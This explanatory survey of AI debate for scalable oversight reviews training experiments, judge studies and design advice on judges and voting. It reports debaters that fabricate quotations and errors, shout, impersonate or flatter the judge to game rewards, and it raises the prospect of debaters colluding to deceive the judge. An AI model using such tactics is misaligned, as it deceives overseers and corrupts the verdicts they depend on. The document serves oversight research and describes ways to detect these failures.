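In ABA, the critic behaved in much the same way, and the proposer replied with capitals, bold type and accusations of its own. Yet the judge's short verdicts focused more on the mathematics than they had in AB. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative reason to value extra turns, but say they had hoped for better later speeches from both sides.

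The prompts did little to restrain the critics' quibbling. One described the critic as an honest broker and told it to confirm correct solutions, while the other told it never to do so. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by late training, because a critic that concedes loses its reward. By then, both prompts produced the same aggressive quibbling.

The same training pressure can override an instruction to give wrong answers. In further runs, a proposer prompted this way followed the instruction at first, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. After training, it solved problems about as well as a proposer with the normal prompt, presumably because correct solutions were easier to defend. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge had no such incentive to change and kept fabricating errors throughout training.

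Writing at length was the most effective tactic, and accuracy collapsed in the early runs without a word limit. Kenton and colleagues think the critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that survives any attack. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, though the accuracy of the solutions held steady.

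The limits also exclude some honest criticism. A subtle error in a long proof may take 300 words to explain to a judge who cannot find it alone. The experiments do not show how many such errors went unreported. Kenton and colleagues call less restrictive ways of balancing the two sides an essential next step.

Another of their experiments suggests that rewarding honesty directly would not be enough, because a critic that can recognise the truth must still persuade the judge of it. They froze the proposer and trained the critic with the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent to learn from or too resistant to changing its verdict.

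### Whether a rebuttal like this counts as a success

Kenton and colleagues would deploy only the proposer's opening solution and discard everything after it. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts, and they accept that the critic may lie. By this standard, a rebuttal full of capital letters succeeds if it leads to better solutions.

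A simple model shows how solutions can improve even when the critic misleads the judge. Let a be the probability that the judge accepts a correct solution and b the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. Solving a problem correctly then raises the proposer's expected reward by a − b. Suppose that 70% of solutions are correct and that a critic learns to shout, which lowers a and b by 30 percentage points each:

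| | a | b | a − b | Share of verdicts that are right | Judge's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 71% | 0.30 |
| After | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 59% | 0.28 |

The judge now rejects half of all correct solutions, but the proposer's incentive to find the right answer is unchanged. If the shouting makes the judge reject everything, a − b falls to zero and the proposer has nothing to learn from. That would explain why accuracy could remain high despite some judge hacking when there is a word limit, but collapse without one.

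A rebuttal strengthens that incentive only if it raises a more than b. The higher MCC under ABA suggests that it did, either because the replies contained some real mathematics or because the debaters' emphatic claims cancelled each other out and the judge went back to the solution.

This training could still make the deployed model less honest. Kenton and colleagues value debate mainly because mistakes in supervision can teach a model that the end justifies the means, and that lesson may spread to other tasks. Yet their own protocol rewards the critic for inventing quotations, and the critic shares its weights with the model they intend to deploy. Discarding the critic's speeches doesn't remove what the weights have learned. The experiments measured the accuracy of solutions, not whether the model became less honest on other tasks. Separate weights for the two roles would reduce this risk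 but need twice the memory.

It also matters whether anyone will read the debate later. Kenton and colleagues mention that a developer could train models to debate and then run full debates after deployment to catch bad behaviour. A person or model judging those debates would rely on the critic's quotations and the proposer's answers, so fabrication would be a failure. The ABA result is therefore a success at training better solutions to maths problems, but not at producing trustworthy arguments.

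### Critics that exploited the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on maths with a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques and judge hacking grew worse. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions even as the proposer improved, much as in the second row of the table above.

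A difference in the tasks could explain the worse hacking. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct on problems from MATH, an easier dataset, and the model could already solve most of them. Kenton and colleagues think Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave it room to improve. An easy dataset also leaves the critic few errors to find. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that attacks only real errors can win at most 5% of debates before an accurate judge, so almost all further reward must come from deception. In the Google DeepMind runs, about a third of the solutions were wrong at the start.

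The turn order also differed. In the longer debates of Wells and colleagues, the proposer gave a rebuttal, but the critic spoke again after it. Some critics learned to call a solution correct at first and then condemn it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. In ABA, the proposer can answer everything the critic says. No experiment has compared these two orders with the same models and problems, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed.

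*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites both results as reasons for optimism about debate training but describes exploitation of the judge as an unsolved problem.

### Selecting the best speeches instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper substitute in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). They generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and had a judge score every resulting debate. They then calculated what would happen if each side used the best of n random drafts. An answer that ranks r-th from the bottom among N drafts is chosen with probability:

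(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 drafts, each has a 2% chance of being chosen when n = 1, but the one the judge rates highest has an 18% chance when n = 10. Raising n approximates stronger training without changing the model, but the debaters alone cost about $500 per problem.

The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 without hidden reasoning as the debater and Qwen3.6-35B as a judge that answered only "yes" or "no". There were 28 problems, chosen because Sonnet usually failed them:

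| Task | Effect of adding a critic | Effect of adding a rebuttal as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Accuracy rises, and selecting for the judge's approval no longer lowers it | Accuracy rises further |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises further |
| miniF2F (formal proofs in the language Lean) | Less judge hacking | Accuracy falls while the proposer wins more often |

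The gains on code and puzzles remained when Arcadia Alignment gave a lone proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used. On the Lean proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate did. The rebuttals may have done harm because this judge could not check whether a cited lemma existed or a proof step would compile, so a confident defence was as convincing for a broken proof as for a sound one. Software can check such proofs exactly, so a designer would rarely need a debate about them.

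The benefit on code and puzzles agrees with the result for the weakened Google DeepMind judge, which also couldn't write out its reasoning. But when Arcadia Alignment let the judge reason about the programming problems, solutions chosen without a critic improved and little else changed. The judge's ability relative to the debaters may matter more than whether it writes out its reasoning.

The two groups disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that once a debate included critiques and rebuttals, choosing the most effective ones added almost nothing to accuracy. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic was no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the proposer.

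Their methods could account for this. Selection works on one problem at a time and can only choose from drafts that the original model writes. A trained proposer carries what it learns from one problem to the next, so it can develop a trick that works on almost any problem, like impersonating the judge. A fixed critic may be unable to counter such a trick. Kenton and colleagues found signs of this transfer between problems when they trained on a fifth of their problems. The ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, perhaps because the judge makes the same mistakes on all kinds of problems.

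A follow-up analysis by Arcadia Alignment adds another explanation. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques greatly improved the choice of solution, while searching for the most damaging critique added little, except in programming debates with a rebuttal. A designer who can generate ten critiques per solution may therefore do better to average the judge's scores over ten ordinary critiques than to use only the most damaging one.

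One of the published critiques shows why the harshest critique may not be the most accurate. The problem was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network, and the proposer's formula was wrong. For two branches of length one, it gives 6, but the correct value is 5. One critic also calculated 6, treated the formula as right for that case, and left the judge 59% in favour of the solution. Another calculated 4 and claimed a counterexample, and the judge's support fell to zero. The second critic reached the right verdict through faulty arithmetic, and a proposer with a rebuttal could have truthfully pointed out the mistake to defend a wrong solution.

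### An earlier success with assigned sides

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first clear benefit from training debaters. They trained Llama 3 8B to argue about short stories that the judge could not read. Each debater defended an assigned answer in an opening speech, read the opponent's opening speech, and then wrote a second speech. The training compared pairs of speeches for the same side and made the model more likely to produce the one that left the judge more confident in that side.

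Arnesen and colleagues found that their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters learned to win. Training a consultant to persuade the judge unopposed did not produce this improvement. They had first fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts because the original version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, when it should have agreed half the time.

To test what replies add, they also used "double consultancy", in which the judge read speeches for both answers but neither speaker had seen the other's. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so reading both sides mattered more than the replies did. But the judge's accuracy rose with the speakers' skill under debate but not under double consultancy. Because the consultants had trained without opponents, the comparison mixes the effect of replies with the effect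 of training.

This study cannot show whether debate improves a model's own answers, because the researchers assigned the answers. The judge also could learn about the story only from the debaters' quotations. In the maths experiments, the proposer chose its answer and the judge saw everything, so a rise in one setting does not predict a rise in the other.

### Signs to watch during training

The clearest warning sign is a reward that rises while the judge's verdicts become less accurate. To detect this, a developer needs some problems with known answers that aren't used in training. For tasks without clear answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful judge, also kept out of training, as a proxy for the truth.

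The MCC needs some care here, because it also depends on how many solutions are correct. In the notation of the earlier model, with p the share of correct solutions and q the share that the judge accepts:

MCC = (a − b) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

If a stays at 80% and b at 50% while the proposer improves from 70% correct to 90%, the MCC falls from 0.30 to 0.21, even though the judge treats correct and wrong solutions as before. A developer should therefore plot a and b separately. A rising b means that the proposer is getting better at passing off wrong solutions as correct, and a falling a means that the critic is getting better at discrediting correct ones.

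Comparing the critic's win rate with the share of wrong solutions gives a minimum rate of mistaken votes. If 26% of solutions are wrong and the critic wins 60% of the votes, at least 34% of all votes must have rejected correct solutions. If the critic wins only 10%, at least 16% must have accepted wrong ones. A steady win rate is not reassuring by itself, because both sides may be learning new tricks at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues checked for this by pitting each version of the proposer against earlier and later critics. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and the proposer after about 40%, and neither kept cycling through old strategies.

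A developer can use speech length as an early warning without an answer key. Critiques that grow longer as the critic wins more often suggest that the judge is rewarding length, and a judge whose explanations keep getting shorter may have stopped checking. Once a word limit applies, critiques will tend to fall just below it, so the developer has to examine their content. A simple program can count capitals and remarks addressed to the judge. It can also test whether each passage the critic quotes appears in the solution, which would have exposed the fabricated quotations in the runs with the weakened judge.

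## Choosing a weaker judge, and where the jury comparison fails

Trained debaters learn to say whatever persuades the judge, so a poor choice of judge can undo the benefits of a well-designed turn order. Courts face a similar problem when they ask jurors without medical training to decide whether a surgeon was negligent.

### The case for the comparison

In a malpractice trial, each side may call a surgeon as an expert witness, and the two may disagree. Jurors who could not have performed the operation can still notice that one expert avoided a question in cross-examination, or that the hospital's own records contradict him. Courts trust them to decide on that basis because each side has a strong incentive to expose the other's weak points. In *Arguing for the Truth?*, Mester, a lawyer, writes that AI debate resembles this system, whose purpose is to put the best evidence before the decision-maker.

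The jury comparison makes it plausible that a judge can assess work it could not produce. But it can't show how often such a judge is right, because real trials have no independent record of the correct verdict. Societies also value juries for reasons other than accuracy. In Cobb County Courier's *AI is showing up in court cases*, a jury scholar argues that only a human jury can grapple with the moral weight of assessing guilt. A judge in AI debate doesn't have that role, and its verdicts are useful only if they tend to be correct.

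### Independent jurors and shared training data

Jurors bring different experience to a case. A nurse may notice something in a medical record that an accountant misses. If their errors are independent, a majority vote can be more accurate than any one juror, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. The chance that at least four of seven judges are right, when each is right with probability p, is:

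P = Σ C(7, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 4 to k = 7

Here C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of seven.

| Accuracy of each judge | Relationship between errors | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Independent | 71% |
| 60% | Identical | 60% |
| 45% | Independent | 39% |

Voting only helps judges who are right more than half the time. If a skilled liar lowers each judge's accuracy to 45%, a majority vote of seven is less accurate than one judge. Also, if every judge gets the same quarter of the questions wrong, adding judges can't raise the majority's accuracy above 75%.

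Language models learn from much of the same text, often by similar methods, so their errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they gave about as much information as two independent votes. A standard formula for the effective number of equally correlated votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between them. With nine judges, a correlation of 0.44 reduces the effective number to two. *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, elmerdata's blog post about Kohli's paper, reports that the best single judge matched or beat the panel in every condition, and that better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

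In Google DeepMind's 2026 training experiments, all eight votes on each debate came from one model, which is closer to asking one juror eight times than to asking eight jurors.

People also share errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats such errors as a weak point of debate and looks for partial remedies in the protocol's design, including when to consult a person and how to train the judges.

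### Advocates with duties and a judge who enforces them

A lawyer may argue a weak case forcefully but may not knowingly lie to the court or offer false evidence. Witnesses testify under oath, and a lawyer who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise. A debater trained only on verdicts has no comparable duty, and the critics that invented quotations when arguing to the weakened judge earned reward for it.

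Software can perform some of these duties, as the quotation checker did in the reading experiments, but only for claims it can check. A debater can still quote accurately and draw a misleading conclusion.

In a jury trial, the judge decides what the jurors hear. If an expert's method is unreliable, the judge can exclude the testimony before the jurors hear it. The judge also explains the law to them, and can decide a civil case without them if no reasonable jury could find for one of the sides. In most AI debates, one model does the work of both judge and jury, so it reads any improper argument and must then disregard it.

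In 2026, Kenton and colleagues wrote instructions that required their judge to do a lot. For solutions without a critic, they told it to ignore persuasive language and decide only whether the original answer was correct. Under their rule of evidence, a solution could use facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree without proof, but it counted as incorrect if it relied on an advanced result without proving it. They left the judge to decide which results were advanced and warned it that the proposer might cite theorems that do not exist.

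This rule could make the judge reject a correct answer because of an unproved theorem. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for blocking invented theorems, but it also lowers the judge's measured accuracy if the answer key contains only the final number. The instruction to ignore persuasive language was not enough, since the judge in the runs without a critic still came to accept solutions that contained praise from an imaginary judge.

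A model that checks closing speeches for new arguments could take on more of the presiding judge's job by also removing unverified quotations and remarks addressed to the judge before the judge reads them. But if debaters train against this filter as well, they will learn what it lets through, so its rules should be as mechanical as possible.

### A new jury for each trial and one judge throughout training

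Trial lawyers seldom argue before the same jurors twice, and any mock jurors they may rehearse with are different people. Debaters in training argue before the same frozen judge thousands of times, which gives them far more chances to learn its weaknesses.

Kenton and colleagues note that persuading a model judge is often easier than solving the task. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied models trained using their own judgments instead of a reference answer. This training assumes that a model can reliably judge whether an answer is correct. Zhou argues that this assumption fails for structural reasons, so the answers become more convincing without becoming more correct.

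Drawing the judge at random from a pool for each debate would make the situation a little more like a trial. With five judges in the pool, a trick that works on only one of them earns a fifth of its former reward on average, but one that works on all five still earns the full reward, so training will favour tricks that exploit errors the judges share. A developer should keep at least one judge out of training, preferably from a different model family, and watch for verdicts where it disagrees with the others.

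Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) analyse this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, which covers debates where each round examines one part of the previous one. They show that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that diverse juries might reduce the risk. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata also stress the worst case across all the claims a debater could steer the debate towards. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of claims. A debater who can choose where the argument ends will look for the other 5%, so the judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to who wins.

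### What people gain from hearing a debate

Carro and colleagues tested human and model judges on 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technical developments. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it supported exploratory research into such flights and later concluded they were not viable.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three simultaneous speeches of up to 100 words. The debaters had no hidden text, and their advantage came from being more knowledgeable or capable than the judge. Across five experiments, 507 people each chose a statement before and after reading the arguments.

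| Procedure | Right before | Right after | Significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Debate, followed by a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Debate, in the experiment with group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | No |
| Debate, followed by a confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

The main gain of 16 points probably overstates the effect, because those judges happened to start at 41.3%, compared with about 48% for all the human judges. The percentages are based on 92 people, so the 95% interval for the final 57.6% is roughly 47% to 68%, and that result alone does not rule out guessing. The experiment with group discussion adds evidence against guessing. When Carro and colleagues combined the two groups, about 61% of judgments after the debate were correct, which is clearly better than chance.

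The judges' confidence was somewhat informative. When judges stated a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% of their judgments were correct. A designer could act on high-confidence verdicts like these and send the rest to a better judge.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested people who already had strong views. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who doubted it, and asked them to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the judge could question them between rounds. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

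| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that it helped mainstream judges most, because their final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, compared with 4.7 points for sceptical judges. The difference was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy. When a mainstream judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time.

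An opponent therefore seems to help people keep correct beliefs. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. This matters for oversight because an expert reviewer usually starts with some correct beliefs, and a persuasive model could talk the reviewer out of them.

### Rhetoric that works on human judges

Even when both sides speak, the style of an argument can affect the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side described the scene, argued its case and gave a rebuttal.

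Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttal to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgment. They made the speeches longer, added jargon, used logical fallacies or repeatedly returned to information the side had presented early. The side with the altered speeches was right in some debates and wrong in others.

The changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The experiment is therefore evidence that manipulative rhetoric sways verdicts in general, but it doesn't show which technique has the largest effect.

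Two features of the design limit what the study shows about rebuttal. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and none away from it, so a typical attempt at manipulation might work less well. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged. The opponent had written its rebuttal in reply to the original argument, so it could not tell the judge that the new version was padded or fallacious.

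Such an objection might have helped. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulating side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This doesn't prove that a warning would work, because people who notice manipulation may be better judges. A good test would let the opponent read the altered speech before replying.

Participants were also more accurate when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). This looks like the opposite of the recency effect in mock trials, but the difference may come from the stories rather than the order. There were only four stories, and the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two and second in the other two.

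### What model judges gain from hearing a debate

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates about science and technology to model judges. When they gave the models no views to adopt, the results were:

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
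| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The paper's title contrasts people who correct their judgments with weaker models that do not, but the people had far more errors to correct. The main human group was wrong 58.7% of the time at first. Debate reduced the human error rate by about 28% and GPT-5.2's by about 37%. Every proprietary model was more accurate after the debate than the people were.

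The models' high scores may also be misleading because the models probably learned many of the facts in training, whereas a judge in real oversight would face questions it could not answer alone. To imitate this, Carro and colleagues told some judges to adopt a false general belief, such as that nobody has built a supersonic aircraft, and others to adopt the true one. This lowered average starting accuracy to about 50%.

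With these instructions, GPT-4o rose from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, both significant gains. Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed overall. Its judges with true beliefs improved from 91.4% to 93.4%, while those with false beliefs fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, so the debate seems to have strengthened the assigned belief in both cases. But the model had instructions both to stay in character and to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

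The comparison shows that a debate can make a model judge worse. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, was right 72% of the time alone but close to chance after a debate. The comparison doesn't establish that people make better judges than models.

### Panels that vote and panels that deliberate

Jurors discuss the case before they give a verdict, and many courts require the verdict to be unanimous. Discussion lets jurors correct each other's mistakes, but it can also pressure a juror who is right but outnumbered.

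Carro and colleagues found that discussion among people did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the group had talked. Voting produced larger gains, with a simple majority rising from 43.1% to 62.5% and a confidence-weighted vote from 45.8% to 65.3%. They calculated these votes from judgments they had already collected. Part of the gain reflects the low starting figures, since individuals were already right about 61% of the time after a debate. A majority vote of three independent judges with 61% accuracy would be right about 66% of the time, which is close to the weighted vote's result.

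No panel of models gained significantly from voting after a debate, whether it had three members or seven. The panel members were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. A bare majority of them were told to hold the true belief in half the trials and the false belief in the other half, so a panel whose judges all voted for their assigned beliefs would have been right half the time. The result shows that debate did not lead the judges to abandon their assigned beliefs, but it is weak evidence about panels whose members form their own views.

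Requiring three copies of the judge to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer in 54% of cases, compared with 5% for those in the majority. When consensus was optional, minority judges who were right changed their answer more often (26%) than minority judges who were wrong (18%), even though those who were right had reported more confidence.

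In mixed panels of seven judges drawn from five models, by contrast, discussion raised accuracy significantly, from 58.3% to 64.3%. But accuracy had been 61.3% before the debate, so debate and discussion together added only three points. The mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the improvement may not come from mixing models. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, the arrangement the jury theorem makes most attractive.

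### When the debaters are much stronger than the judge

The surgeon in a malpractice trial knows more medicine than the jurors but isn't generally more intelligent. An AI judge may face debaters that are better at everything, including persuasion. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how this gap affects oversight with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A supervisor with rating E_G defeats an opponent with rating E_H with probability:

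p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Engels and colleagues gave each model a rating for general ability and separate ratings for each role in four oversight games. A supervisor wins about 9% of the time against an opponent rated 400 points higher. In debate, they treated the judge as the supervisor and the debaters as its opponents.

The judge's rating rose with its general ability on three of four sets of questions, while the debaters' ratings barely changed. A stronger model argues both sides better, so its extra skill partly cancels out. This suggests that spending money on a better judge is more useful than spending it on holding the debaters back. That conclusion assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

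They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which would then supervise a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and two steps that each succeed 72% of the time both succeed only 52% of the time. With a general gap of 400 points between the first supervisor and the final model, the best arrangement succeeded 51.7% of the time for debate and 9.4% to 13.5% for the other three games. The rates fell as the gap widened.

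Debate did best, but it succeeded only about half the time, which a judge choosing at random between two answers would also do. The calculation extrapolates from early 2025 models answering fairly simple questions, so its exact figures shouldn't guide a design. The finding that success falls as the capability gap grows is more likely to hold.

### Choosing a person or a model

Human judges are too slow and expensive for most training. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes each. At that rate, one human verdict on each of 10,000 debates would take about 1,830 hours and cost about $33,000 at the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid. Training can require far more than 10,000 verdicts.

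People also make mistakes that models may avoid. Khan and colleagues reviewed wrong verdicts in human-judged debates and found that in 25% of them, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. In *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (University of Chicago Law School), Eric Posner describes an experiment in which a defendant's likeability slightly influenced professional judges in a war crimes case, while an AI model simply applied the law. But that model had not faced debaters trained to find its weaknesses.

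It is sensible to use a model as the judge during training and have people check a sample of its verdicts. The sample should include debates chosen at random, not just those where the model was unsure, because a judge that falls for a trick may be confident every time.

This review can serve as an appeal. Courts of appeal mainly correct legal errors and seldom replace a jury's view of the facts. An AI designer can go further and have a better judge decide the whole dispute again. In training, the review must happen before the reward changes the model. Otherwise, the model will already have learned from a verdict that a person later overturns.

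### Choosing the number of judges and how they vote

One well-chosen judge is a better starting point than a panel. A designer who has labelled problems can check whether a second judge would add much by counting how often both judges are wrong on the same problem. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of the problems. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4%. If both are wrong on 15%, the second judge mostly repeats the first one's mistakes.

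Using models from different families is worth trying, but Kohli's result shows that it may not be enough. Assigning personas is even less predictable. Rahman and colleagues report that model judges with human-like personas reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 69.8% without them. Carro and colleagues' judges with assigned beliefs were less accurate than the same models without them, and close to human accuracy. Giving judges different evidence or tools may do more to reduce the errors they share. For example, one judge could run the code while another compares it with the specification.

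The voting rule depends on the use of the verdict. Suppose that each of three independent judges accepts 90% of correct work and 20% of incorrect work:

| Rule for acceptance | Correct work accepted | Incorrect work accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| Majority of three | 97% | 10% | 87 points |
| All three | 73% | 0.8% | 72 points |

Unanimity suits deciding whether to deploy a piece of work, when accepting an error is much worse than asking for another attempt. In training, the difference between the two acceptance rates is what matters, so a majority is better. If the three judges make identical errors, all three rules give the same result as one judge.

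Combining judges' scores takes more care than counting their votes. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL* that one corrupted judge can distort a panel's average score without limit. A limited scale reduces the damage but does not remove it. If four judges score a solution 3, 3, 3 and 4 out of 10 and a deceived judge gives it 10, the average is 4.6 but the median is still 3.

### Instructing the judge

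The judge should decide whether the work is correct and give that decision only once. In a small experiment by Mester, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to name both the right answer and the winning debater. In six debates it chose "true" as the answer but gave the win to the debater arguing for "false", apparently because that debater had argued better. A trial judge who receives inconsistent answers from a jury can send the jurors back to reconsider. Software can also send inconsistent answers back to the judge, or prevent them by working out the winner from the judge's answer.

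Rules from competitive debate can be risky for a judge. Under the sample instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), any unanswered argument counts as conceded, and late replies to early arguments are discounted. The first rule rewards a critic for listing more weak objections than the proposer has room to answer. It is safer for the judge to check unanswered objections itself, and to treat silence as evidence only when the other side had a turn and enough space to reply.

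Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments separately before they reach a verdict. They cite research in which checklists reduced variation between courtroom judges' decisions. In their own study, participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Nobody has shown that telling a judge to focus on such evidence produces the same improvement.

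A judge can also record an answer, with a confidence level, before it reads the debate. The designer can then count how often the debate changes a wrong answer to a right one, and how often it does the reverse. Answering early might make the judge less likely to change its answer, so one copy of the model could answer first and a fresh copy could judge the debate.
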